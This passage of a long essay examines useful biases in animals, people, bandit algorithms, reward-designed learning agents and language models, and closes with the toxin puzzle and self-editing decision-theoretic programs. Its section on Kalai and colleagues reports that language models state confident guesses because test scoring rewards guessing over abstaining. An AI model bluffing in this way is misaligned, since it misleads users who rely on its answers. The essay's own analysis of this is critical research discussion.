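*Trends in Ecology & Evolution* published Johnson and colleagues' defence in the same issue as a more sceptical article, *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, 2013). Marshall and colleagues argue that recent explanations of overconfidence were still inadequate. They ask researchers to distinguish cognitive biases from outcome biases, which concern how an animal behaves. In their terms, outcome biases are suboptimal, but cognitive biases can be optimal.

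The deer can have either kind of bias without the other. A well-fed mutant has a cognitive bias but runs exactly when it should. An accurate deer that can't lower its threshold has no cognitive bias but stays too often. A starving mutant has both kinds of bias.

It is often hard to tell whether behaviour is suboptimal, because the answer depends on the period and environment we consider. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, therefore define an outcome bias as only an apparent departure from rational choice. In nature, conditions change, but good or bad conditions tend to last for a while. Laboratory experiments usually remove this pattern, so a rule that exploits it can look foolish there.

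Honeybees are more likely to abandon a 20 per cent sugar solution if they have learned to expect 50 per cent than if they have had 20 per cent all along. A bee's past experience doesn't predict what it will get next in the laboratory, but outside it may be a useful guide to how conditions change.

Birds, insects and fish also prefer a food source that they discovered when they were hungry, even if another is just as good. This can make sense if hunger is a sign of hard times and the best source in hard times differs from the best one in good times. Choosing well matters most when food is scarce, so animals do better if they learn more strongly from what worked then.

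Fawcett and colleagues also explain how an animal can benefit from behaving as if there were fewer predators than there are. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a young bird must survive twenty days before it can breed. It is equally likely that there are many hawks or few, and the bird can't tell which. The table gives its chance of surviving one day.

| | Many hawks | Few hawks |
|---|---|---|
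| Mostly hide | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Mostly feed | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Over a single day, hiding is better, with an average survival chance of 74 per cent against about 65 per cent for feeding. But if the number of hawks stays the same for all twenty days, a bird that hides has a 33 per cent chance of surviving to breed, and one that feeds has a 41 per cent chance. Where there are many hawks, the bird will almost certainly die whatever it does, so its overall chance depends mainly on how well it does where there are few. If the number of hawks changed at random every day, hiding would be better over the whole period too.

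The birds in this example could behave optimistically without holding optimistic beliefs. A bird with accurate beliefs would also feed if it wanted to live long enough to breed. An experimenter who tested these birds for one day might still call them too optimistic.

People's belief in streaks may come from a similar mismatch. Fruit and other resources tend to occur in clumps, so finding one is usually a good reason to expect more nearby. A person who brings that expectation to a new computer game hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. The same rule can lead a gambler to expect a run of reds to continue, but if he knows how roulette works, he has much less excuse, because he has good evidence that each spin is independent.

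Explanations like these are easy to invent after the fact, especially since similar models can explain both optimism and pessimism. Fawcett and colleagues accept that a model should also make predictions. They expect many of these biases to be stronger in animals that depend on clumped, short-lived food, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazing animals with a steady supply. Researchers have found the honeybees' reaction to disappointment in bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads or pigeons. Biologists could test whether environments explain such differences by letting fruit flies evolve for many generations under different patterns of change.

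### Positive illusions

McKay and Dennett look for false beliefs that selection favoured because the beliefs themselves were beneficial. This excludes lucky accidents, such as getting a departure time wrong and missing a plane that crashes. It also excludes cautious policies and the false alarms of a useful alarm system. We may want a sensitive smoke alarm, but we don't benefit when toast sets it off.

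Comforting delusions don't clearly qualify either. McKay and Dennett describe a musician, paralysed in a car accident, who believed that his former partner was still faithful although she had cut off contact and found someone else. His psychiatrist thought the belief protected him from despair. But selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, and a belief can make someone feel better without doing that.

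A useful false belief also has to last. People who wear glasses that distort their vision make mistakes at first, but they adjust within days and can then act on what they see. Similarly, an alarm clock that ran ten minutes fast would help its owner only until he noticed. So if one part of the mind always misled the rest in the same way, the rest might learn to correct for it.

McKay and Dennett conclude that, of the candidates they consider, only positive illusions meet their criteria. These are people's tendencies to overestimate their own qualities, their control over events and how well their future will go. The psychologist Shelley Taylor and others have argued that such illusions improve people's well-being and help them cope.

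Haselton and Nettle explain optimism differently, as a form of error management. They argue that people do better to overestimate their chances than to judge them accurately when they have little to lose by trying and a lot to gain by succeeding. In *Born to be Biased?*, Jefferson (2017) finds several problems with this explanation.

She gives the example of someone who thinks they have a 40 per cent chance of success when it is really 20 per cent. If the potential gain is large enough compared with the cost, they should try even if they know their real chances. Suppose success is worth 100. If trying costs 15, both estimates favour trying, so the optimism makes no difference. If trying costs 30, an accurate person wouldn't try, but the optimist tries and loses 10 on average. For someone who otherwise weighs costs and benefits correctly, overestimating their chances can only do harm.

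Optimism could still help someone who is too cautious. Suppose she won't try unless the expected gain is at least twice the cost. If trying costs 15 and she knows her real chances, she expects to gain 20 and doesn't try. If she thinks her chances are 40 per cent, she expects to gain 40 and tries, as she should. Jefferson suggests that optimism may work in roughly this way, by making reasonable risks easier to take. It would then make up for another limitation, as the deer's mutation does.

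An optimistic belief can also make success more likely. If our optimist's confidence makes her work harder and raises her real chance to 30 per cent, trying may be worthwhile for her even at a cost of 25, though it would not be for someone with a 20 per cent chance. This is closer to what McKay and Dennett are looking for, since the belief itself helps her. But once we know the effect of her confidence, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, and hers is still 0.4.

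Jefferson's main objection is that optimism has no fixed connection with action. An animal that thinks it sees a snake avoids it, so we can compare the consequences of being right and wrong. But someone who thinks he is unlikely to be mugged may be taking precautions, or he may see no need for any. Unless we know which, we can't tell whether his optimism leads him to make the less harmful mistake.

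Optimism sometimes seems to lead people to make the more harmful of two errors. During an influenza outbreak at a college, the students who were unrealistically optimistic also had less intention of taking precautions such as washing their hands. People who are too confident about a new business may keep putting money into it, so they lose more if it fails. But a 1992 study by Taylor and her colleagues linked optimism about AIDS with healthier behaviour among men with HIV. Jefferson also accepts that optimism might still be beneficial overall, even if it is harmful in a few cases.

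Optimism also doesn't seem to vary with costs and benefits as error management theory predicts. People make less optimistic predictions when they have more information or expect to have to justify themselves. They are more optimistic when they can easily picture the typical victim of a misfortune and see that they differ from that person. For example, a slim man may feel safe from heart attacks because he pictures the typical victim as an overweight smoker. These influences don't depend much on what people would gain or lose by acting on their predictions.

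Johnson and colleagues' list of constraints, published four years earlier, gives reasons why selection might use false beliefs to produce useful behaviour. It doesn't answer these objections, because Jefferson doubts that optimism reliably produces useful behaviour at all. She suggests a better reply, which is that perhaps our ancestors were optimistic mainly about immediate tasks, where it was obvious what to do and what would happen if they failed. Optimism about a pension or a business might then be like a taste for sugar, which was useful when food was scarce and can be harmful now. But Haselton and Nettle claim much more than this, since they apply their explanation to whatever people in a given culture value, including success at college.

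## Biases and goals that engineers build into learning systems

Engineers know what they have built into their learning systems and can remove it to measure the difference, whereas researchers who study evolved biases have to infer from behaviour what selection built and under what limits. Some of the most successful learning programs treat poorly known options as better than they probably are, or pursue goals that their engineers don't share.

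### Optimism about slot machines

A gambler faces several slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. If she always plays the one with the best record so far, an unlucky start can make her abandon the best machine permanently. Suppose one machine pays $1 nine times in ten and another pays $1 six times in ten, and she tries each once. There is a 6 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.6) that the better machine pays nothing and the worse one pays. The better machine's average is then zero and the worse machine's average will always be above zero, so she never goes back to the better machine and earns 30 cents a play less, on average, than she would there.

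Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem. The engineer wants a program that wins almost as much as someone who knew the best machine from the start, and the average shortfall is the program's "regret". In 1985, Lai and Robbins showed that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) describes a simple rule, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), whose regret grows no faster than that.

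The program first plays every machine once. Before each later play, it gives every machine *j* an index

average payout of *j* + √(2 ln *n* / *n*ⱼ)

and plays the machine with the highest one. Here *n* is the total number of plays so far, *n*ⱼ is the number of plays of machine *j*, and payouts lie between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the program tries the machine more often. It grows slowly while the program is playing other machines.

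Suppose machine A has paid $1 in 48 plays out of 80, and machine B in 10 out of 20.

| | Plays | Average payout | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 80 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Machine B | 20 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 |

The program plays B, although A has the better record. If B keeps giving a reward half the time, its bonus shrinks with each play. After 29 more plays, B's index is 0.945 and A's is 0.949, so the program returns to A.

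A machine can have a high index because it has paid well or because the program has hardly tried it, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that either is a good reason to play it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains why this optimism can't do much harm. Each machine has a floor and a ceiling, and its true average almost certainly lies between them. The program picks the machine with the highest ceiling, so if it picks B, B's ceiling is at least as high as the best machine's true average. B's true average is no lower than B's floor. The program therefore loses at most the distance between B's floor and ceiling, which shrinks as it learns more about B.

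For the machines that pay nine times in ten and six times in ten, the limit Auer and colleagues prove is about $308 over 100,000 plays. The gambler who follows the best record so far loses $1,800 on average from the unlucky start alone.

The index guides the program well, but it isn't anyone's credence or best estimate. Machine B never pays more than $1, so nobody could expect it to pay $1.18 on average. Someone who started with no idea of B's rate and saw it pay ten times in twenty should have a credence of 0.5 that it will pay next time. Auer and colleagues also make the bonus so large that, for a machine with any given number of trials, the probability that the true average is above the index is at most 1/*n*⁴, or one in a hundred million after 100 plays. A best estimate shouldn't be almost certain to be too high. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits*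 (2013) calls the index a "heuristic value" and keeps it separate from the estimated average. The program also keeps them separate, so it has a behavioural bias towards unfamiliar machines but not a cognitive one.

An agent with accurate credences could often make the same choice for its own reasons. Given the figures in the table, B has roughly a one in five chance of being the better machine. With thousands of plays to come, it is worth giving up a few cents a play to find out. But if only one play is left, the agent should play A, which it expects to pay 60 cents against B's 50. UCB1 still plays B, because its formula doesn't include the number of plays remaining. An engineer who doesn't know when the plays will stop may have good reason to install the rule, even though an agent that does know may have good reason to depart from it.

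Optimism isn't the only way to explore well. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the ideal solution as intractable, so engineers compare rules that a computer can run. Auer and colleagues tested several on seven sets of machines. A rule that usually plays the machine with the best record, but sometimes picks one at random, almost always did best if they tuned it to the set. If they tuned it badly, its results quickly got worse. A version of UCB1 with a bonus at most about 35 per cent as large as the original's mostly did about as well without such tuning, and it did much better than the original in nearly every test. The researchers needed only to see that a smaller bonus made the program win more, whereas if the bonus expressed a belief about the machines, they would have needed evidence about the machines to reduce it so much.

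### Giving an agent a different goal

Engineers usually reward a learning agent for exactly what they want it to achieve. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether some other reward would get them more of it. They call the reward that does so the optimal reward, and define it as

*r*\* = argmax Σ P(*E*) × E[F(*h*) when agent *A* learns from reward *r* in environment *E*]

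taken over all the rewards *r* that the agent can use. P(*E*) is the probability of each environment, *h* is everything that happens in the agent's life, and F(*h*) is how good that life is by the designer's measure. Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality has the same form, but there the engineer chooses a program. Here the program, with all its limitations, stays fixed, and the engineer chooses what it will try to get.

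The designer's own objective is always one of the candidate rewards, so the optimal reward can't do worse than that objective by the designer's measure, though it might do no better. Singh and colleagues looked for cases where it does better.

In one experiment, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a three-by-three grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it until it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

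The bird learns what tends to follow each action and plans ahead, but it assumes that its current observations contain everything relevant. So it can't use the fact that it has just looked in a corridor and found nothing. Its model also predicts worms in places where it has found them before, although the next worm never appears in the same place as the last.

Singh and colleagues tried rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty part is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. They varied the weights of the two parts and averaged the results over 200 runs.

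| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's objective | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating usually gets stuck, because it plans around worms that aren't there, and it eats far less than a bird that moves at random. The best reward favours novelty over food. Repeating an action after ten steps earns the bird 0.89 for novelty, while eating a worm adds only 0.147. A bird with this reward eats more than 370 times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating. The weight on eating still matters, because without it the bird would eat worms only for the novelty.

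This goes further than the "shaping" rewards that engineers already used to speed up learning. Shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged, and their influence fades as the agent learns. The bird, however, needs to keep exploring all its life, so its taste for novelty has to last.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, examined what happens when the agent has fewer limitations. They ran the same task for 200,000 steps and added an agent that keeps track of which corridors it has checked since its last meal. That agent ate about 1,150 worms per 10,000 steps. The limited bird ate about 745 per 10,000 steps with the best reward, and fewer than two in all 200,000 steps with the designer's objective. Rewarding novelty therefore made up for much, but not all, of the limitation.

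Sorg and colleagues also let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that can't plan at all moves at random whatever its reward. One that can plan eight or more steps ahead can always find its way to the worm, so the designer's objective is already the best reward. For birds between these limits, a different reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. They conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a goal different from its designer's, but they don't prove it.

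The researchers searched again for the best reward at each planning depth. An engineer who improved a bird's planning without also updating its reward might get a bird that could go straight to the worm but preferred to wander. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argued that an agent's limits also affect which desires natural selection favours. In their view, if people fully understood how the world works, selection would favour wanting as many descendants as possible. Because people don't, it favours wanting things like food and sex.

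A reward can also suit more than one environment. Sorg and colleagues built a grid with a dark room, where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart, and another with a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. In both, the best rewards discouraged the agent from entering places that its model predicted badly. In the windy grid, the agent got 0.078 worms a step with the reward tuned for the dark room, 0.081 with the reward tuned for the windy grid, and 0.034 with the designer's objective. This is encouraging, but both grids are small and the agent had the same kind of model in each.

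In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent could get food only by opening a box and eating immediately. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening boxes slightly attractive in itself, so the agent "played" with them and had learned what to do by the time food arrived. Some other rewards led agents to keep the boxes open more of the time, but those agents often didn't stop to eat.

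Rewarding anything except the final goal can be dangerous. The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, advises engineers to use the reward to specify what they want, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues think this is still good advice for anyone choosing a reward by intuition, but they found theirs by search, testing 54,000 rewards in the experiment with the boxes. Later researchers have had programs search for rewards. The method in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), for example, learns a reward that improves the agent's performance over its whole lifetime, as measured by the designer's standard.

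The bird that likes novelty has no obvious reason to object to how it behaves. Evidence can't show its taste for novelty to be false, because a taste isn't a belief, and exploring the corridors is a good way to satisfy it. Like Donald, whose pride makes him refuse blackmail, the bird does what the designer wants without acting against its own aims. But its beliefs about worms are as poor as before, and the new goal only makes its mistakes less harmful.

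The experiment with the boxes also produced something closer to a useful false belief. Among the rewards based only on eating, the best one gave the agent a small negative reward whenever it was hungry, which was most of the time. The agent's starting estimates were all close to zero, so they were too high for almost everything it could do. Each action it tried turned out worse than predicted, so it moved on to others. Unlike UCB1, which keeps its bonus separate from its estimates, this agent explored because the estimates themselves were too optimistic, and they helped it only until experience corrected them.

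### Confident guessing by language models

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a huge amount of it. Companies that build these models want them to give correct answers and to admit when they don't know. The models still "hallucinate", meaning they state plausible falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model called DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

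The paper's explanation is that developers mark models much as schools mark exams. On most tests, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero, as it is even for a random guess at someone's birthday (about 1 in 365).

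Kalai and colleagues propose taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a level of confidence stated in the instructions. An answer then scores on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. This is the same sort of threshold as the one that told the deer when to run. The table shows what happens to an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right. For a threshold of 0.75, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.

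| Threshold *t* | Points lost for an error | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 |

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Both know the answers to 700 and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The cautious model leaves those 300 blank and scores 700. The other guesses, gets 60 more right and 240 wrong, and scores 760. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guessing model would score 520 and the cautious model would still score 700.

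Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". They conclude that a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests reward guessing, and that developers should change how the main tests are scored.

### The guess and the assertion

A student who doesn't know a date loses nothing by writing "30 September" in an exam, and everyone understands that she may be guessing. If she gives the same answer to a friend who is planning a party, without saying she is unsure, she claims to know something she doesn't. Guessing may likewise improve a language model's score, but stating the guess confidently goes beyond the evidence. The bonus in UCB1 stays inside the program, whereas users read the model's sentence and may rely on it.

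Measuring calibration helps to separate the two. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70 per cent. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after it had learned from text, but less so after reinforcement learning. Those results date from 2023, so they are a poor guide to newer models.

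Even a calibrated model can hallucinate. It may reasonably give each possible birthday a probability of about 1/365 and still produce the sentence "His birthday is 7 March". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that a model that predicts text well can be expected to make some errors of this kind, even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to models that can say "I don't know". Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a model that has just been trained on the text can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

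So the marking scheme doesn't create the first errors, but it is supposed to explain why later training fails to remove them. The evidence for this is less complete. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing gets the best score and show that most of the tests they examined reward it, but they don't train one model under two marking schemes and compare how often each version guesses. Companies also train their models on much besides these tests.

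The proof also explains the guess better than it explains the confident tone. It compares giving an answer with giving none, so it doesn't rule out "probably 30 September", which would earn full marks from a grader who looked only at the date. Kalai and colleagues say that graders usually give no credit to answers that express uncertainty. Where that is true, grading also encourages the confident tone, but this follows from how graders treat uncertain answers, not from the proof.

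Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their scheme treats all errors alike, though a wrong dose of medicine matters more than a wrong birthday, and it doesn't account for partly right answers or requests for clarification. Letting a model search the web reduces hallucination, but the scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. However, they reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program could use a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent anything, although it would be a very limited language model.

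It is unclear whether a language model has aims that could make guessing rational. If it aimed to score well, guessing would be the right choice on these tests. But training may make high-scoring answers more common without giving the model any interest in its score, much as selection spreads a useful instinct. Either way, a one-in-five chance of being right doesn't justify stating an answer without qualification. The bluffing also doesn't serve the developers, who wanted a model that people could trust and used test scores as a rough measure of that. A designer who judged the bluffing model by how useful it was to people might not call it a successful design.

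If the instructions stated the threshold, developers could check whether a model can adjust to it by asking the same questions with *t* set at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and counting the errors. At 0.9, a model that answers only when its chance of being right is above *t* should get more than 90% of its answers right, and it should abstain more often than at the lower settings. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration" and leave open whether existing models have it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays after being told to answer only if it knew, which suggests that instructions alone may not be enough.

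## What an agent should do once it knows how it was designed

The bird with a taste for novelty never learns that an engineer gave it that taste, but other agents can find out how they came to be the way they are, and some helped make themselves that way. A woman who makes a plan tonight for tomorrow is, in a small way, designing the person who will carry it out. She knows what the plan is for, so we can ask whether her reasons for making it are also reasons to follow it tomorrow.

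### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who puts a vial of toxin in front of someone. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. Once she has the money, she is free to change her mind about drinking.

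She would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But nothing she does in the afternoon can affect a payment that arrived in the morning, so she doesn't need to be ill. She therefore considers intending to drink the toxin and changing her mind after midnight. But if that is her plan, she doesn't intend to drink it, and the scanner will show this.

The billionaire's contract forbids her to give herself a separate reason to drink, such as by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. In Newcomb's problem, people usually find the million only if they take one box. She looks for similar evidence that people get the money only if they go on to drink, but nobody has had the offer before her. As midnight approaches, she is still trying to convince herself that she will drink it.

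Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. He thinks they depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence. The woman would get a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to actually drink it.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows.

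1. By tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, whatever she does then.
2. So she will have no good reason to drink the toxin, and the pain will be a good reason not to.
3. She knows this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do something that they believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
5. So she can't form the intention, and she can't win the money.

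### Judging the plan or the act

The reply that Levy thinks is most popular among philosophers rejects the second step. Drinking the toxin won't benefit the woman, but something in the past may still give her a reason to drink it. She rationally formed an intention to drink it, and everything has turned out as she expected. According to this reply, if it is rational to intend to do something in certain circumstances, it is rational to do it when those circumstances arise.

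Gauthier needs a principle like this because he accepts the fourth step. As MacIntosh (2013) summarises his view, it is rational to intend to do something only if one can expect doing it to be rational. So the woman can rationally form the intention only if she can expect drinking the toxin to be rational.

One might defend the principle by saying that she promised herself she would drink. Levy answers that she made the promise only to get rich, so it gives her at most a practical reason to drink, and the pain is a stronger practical reason not to. The promise has already served its purpose, and breaking it hurts nobody.

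Gauthier's own defence compares whole courses of action. Suppose a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000.

| Course of action | Result |
|---|---|
| Intend to drink, and drink | $990,000 |
| Don't intend to drink, and don't drink | $0 |
| Intend to drink, then change her mind | $1,000,000 |

Changing her mind gives the best result, but Gauthier says she can't adopt that course, because someone who plans to abandon an intention doesn't have it. Of the other two courses, intending to drink and then drinking is much better. When the afternoon comes, she is still better off carrying out the plan than if she had never made it, so on Gauthier's later test she should drink. McClennen's resolute agent, who treats a good plan as a reason to follow it, would presumably drink too.

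Levy agrees that intending to drink and then drinking is better than doing neither, but he doesn't think this makes drinking rational. Gauthier judges a course of action by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course. Judging the act in the same way means comparing drinking with not drinking, and drinking is worse by $10,000. Gauthier would have to explain why we should compare outcomes when choosing between courses of action but not when choosing between the acts within them, and Levy finds no argument for this in Gauthier's work. People may do better in the long run by sticking to good plans, but some steps in a good plan could still be irrational.

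Gauthier's answer, in *Assure and Threaten*, is that the right way for someone to deliberate is whichever way makes her life go best. He thinks this may not be to deliberate about one act at a time, though he grants that it is natural to assume that someone who wants her life to go well should just consider how each act would affect it. Levy replies, as Parfit did, that the benefits of accepting a principle don't show that it is true. It is also hard to see how Gauthier's answer would persuade a woman who already has the money and is looking at the vial.

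Lewis takes a similar line to Levy on nuclear deterrence. In *Devil's Bargains*, he judges the intention and the act separately, refusing to infer that an act is rational because the intention was, or that an intention is irrational because the act would be. On this view, it would be rational for the woman to have the intention and irrational for her to drink. That may well be right, but it doesn't help her to form the intention.

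A designer would have an easier job because she could build an agent that wrongly believes, until the money arrives, that it will have to drink the toxin to be paid. The agent would easily form the intention, collect the million, learn the truth and pour the toxin away. But this works only if the agent doesn't find out too early how it was designed.

### Correcting a known bias

Other useful mistakes may depend on ignorance in the same way. Suppose a novelist checks her past predictions and finds that she multiplies her odds of success by four, as the mutant deer multiplied the odds of a wolf by nine. She feels 50 per cent sure that a publisher will take her new book. That is odds of 1, and dividing by four gives 0.25, or a credence of 0.2. In general, if she feels confident to degree *p* and her bias multiplies the odds by *k*, her corrected credence is

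*p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*))

Once she knows about the bias, her evidence supports the corrected figure. But correcting her belief may not make her better off. Suppose that selling the book is worth $20,000 to her and that submitting it takes effort worth $1,000. She is too timid to submit a book unless she thinks it has at least an even chance of selling. While she is biased, her overconfidence makes up for her timidity, so she submits this one, and her expected gain is 0.2 × $20,000 − $1,000 = $3,000. After the correction, she thinks the book will probably fail, so she doesn't submit it and gains nothing.

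If she can overcome the timidity as well, she will do better than she did with the bias. She should submit any book with more than a 5 per cent chance, rather than only those with at least a 20 per cent chance, as before. Accurate beliefs will also help her with other decisions, such as whether to resign from her job before the publisher replies. So an agent that discovers a bias should also try to find out what purpose the bias served.

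Knowing where a bias came from can show when to correct it. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a forum post, discusses people's tendency to think something is common if they can easily remember an example. For our distant ancestors, a story about someone eaten by a lion usually meant lions were nearby. A news story about a fatal shark attack may describe the only one in a country of 300 million people. Someone who understands this difference can discount the news story and still listen to a neighbour's warning.

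According to the same post, people may have evolved an inflated view of themselves because it helps them convince others. If so, a salesman who privately corrects his view of himself can still tell customers that he is the best in the company, but he will be lying, and he may be less convincing.

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) describes a proposed explanation of the placebo effect, in which patients recover faster because they believe they are receiving treatment. Healing uses energy that the body might need in an emergency, so healing faster may be advantageous when there are signs that recovery is near and food is plentiful. The belief that a treatment is working could be one of these signs. If this is right, a patient who discovers that her pills contain only sugar may lose some of the benefit. She might have had a good reason not to find out, but once she has, that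 reason is not evidence that the pills contain medicine.

Desires can survive this kind of discovery more easily than mistakes can. Donald may learn that an engineer gave him his pride to keep blackmailers away, but this doesn't show that his pride is false, and he may still prefer ruin to paying. A designer who expects her agent to learn how it works would therefore do better to rely on its desires than on its mistakes. But the agent might still reject a desire once it knew the reason for it, as Stanovich hopes people will do with some of theirs.

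### Theories that recommend disbelief

People may be better off not believing certain theories of rationality. Parfit (1984) considers the standard theory, on which it is rational to do what is best for oneself, in a world where everyone can read everyone else's dispositions. A person there would benefit from becoming someone who always carries out threats, even when doing so is very harmful to them. They could then demand the largest share of the profits from any joint project by threatening to pull out. The best defence would be to become someone who always ignores threats, like the islander. People would also benefit from being trustworthy, as Gauthier argued.

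Parfit then supposes that people can't acquire these dispositions unless they believe that the resulting acts are rational. By the standard theory, they should therefore make themselves believe that it is irrational to do what is worse for themselves, except when keeping promises or ignoring threats. These exceptions contradict the standard theory. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if, by its own standards, everyone should come to believe some other theory instead.

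He doesn't think this counts against the theory. People who gave it up for this reason would be better off, and being better off is the only aim the theory gives them. The truth about rationality would be "depressingly convoluted", but we can't assume it is simple just because we would like it to be.

Philosophers have had a similar debate about morality. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) argues against Parfit's tolerance of moral theories whose aims people would achieve less well if they tried to achieve them. Akiba's *What are the Problems (if any) of Self-Effacing Moral Theories?* defends self-effacing theories against several objections, including that they fail to guide action and require self-deception.

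Both of these objections matter for an agent that knows how it was designed. Suppose a woman makes herself believe it is rational to ignore threats. If she remembers that she did this only because it was useful, she has the same reason to correct the belief as the novelist has to correct her optimism. So she may have to forget why she did it, or find another argument that convinces her. If she keeps the belief and someone with a bomb then threatens her by mistake, the standard theory can't guide her because she no longer believes it. She ignores the threat and dies, as the islander would if he kept his coconut. Parfit calls such a person "rationally irrational". If she goes back to the standard theory instead, she gives in to the threat.

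### Agents that rewrite themselves

A program that can edit its own code might not need to persuade itself of anything in order to change how it will act. If it follows causal decision theory (CDT) and expects a predictor to scan it tomorrow for Newcomb's problem, it can affect the forecast by editing its code today. By CDT, it should therefore make itself take one box. A designer who follows CDT would also make the program take one box if she wrote it before the forecast.

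Suppose such a program will face Newcomb's problem ten times next month, with predictors who never make mistakes. Four of the predictors scanned it last week, and the other six will scan it next week. The table compares this program with a CDT program that can't edit itself and with a program that its designer built as a one-boxer before any of the scans.

| Program | Four problems with old scans | Six problems with new scans | Total |
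|---|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT and can't edit itself | $4,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Follows CDT and edits itself today | $4,000 | $6,000,000 | $6,004,000 |
| Always takes one box | $4,000,000 | $6,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

Letting the program edit itself closes three-fifths of the gap between the first program and the last. The rest remains because, according to CDT, the program has no reason to become a one-boxer in the four problems where the scan is already over. An edit can affect the forecast only if it comes before the predictor collects her information, which she may do long before she makes the forecast. If she scanned the program last week but won't study the scan until next week, an edit now can't affect what she finds.

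The edited program therefore has to check how old each predictor's information is. A defender of FDT may find this arbitrary, since the problems are otherwise identical and the predictors equally accurate. A defender of CDT can reply that the edit affects the contents of only six of the ten boxes, and that this is the difference that matters in CDT.

A further difficulty resembles the toxin puzzle. Once the new scans are over, taking one box no longer has the best effects in any of the ten problems. If the program still accepts CDT and can still edit itself, it will change itself back and take both boxes. The predictors will foresee this and leave the boxes empty. So the edit has to be irreversible, or it has to change the program's standards so that the program won't choose to reverse the edit. An irreversible edit works like the hitman in Kavka's story, by preventing a later change of mind.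 A change of standards makes CDT self-effacing. In both cases, CDT supports the edit but not the later decision to take one box.

An agent can sometimes influence a prediction without changing itself. A reader of *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* discussed a case in which someone is stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue her only if he expects her to pay him $100 afterwards, and he looks her up online to see what she has written about situations like this. The reader pointed out that, according to CDT, she should write in advance that she would pay, while secretly planning to refuse. This works if the driver relies on what she has written. If he can detect her disposition, then before he looks she has to become someone who would really pay.

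### When a design is evidence

An agent can also have a more ordinary reason to trust its design. Suppose a man is strongly reluctant to eat a mushroom that looks safe to him. His parents, who gathered mushrooms, taught him this reluctance when he was small. He has reason to trust it because they didn't want him to poison himself, they knew more about mushrooms than he does, and he is in the same woods where they taught him.

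Say that half the mushrooms in these woods are poisonous, that his own judgement is right 70 per cent of the time, and that the reluctance is right 90 per cent of the time. If they go wrong independently, the chance that a mushroom is poisonous when he judges it safe but feels reluctant is

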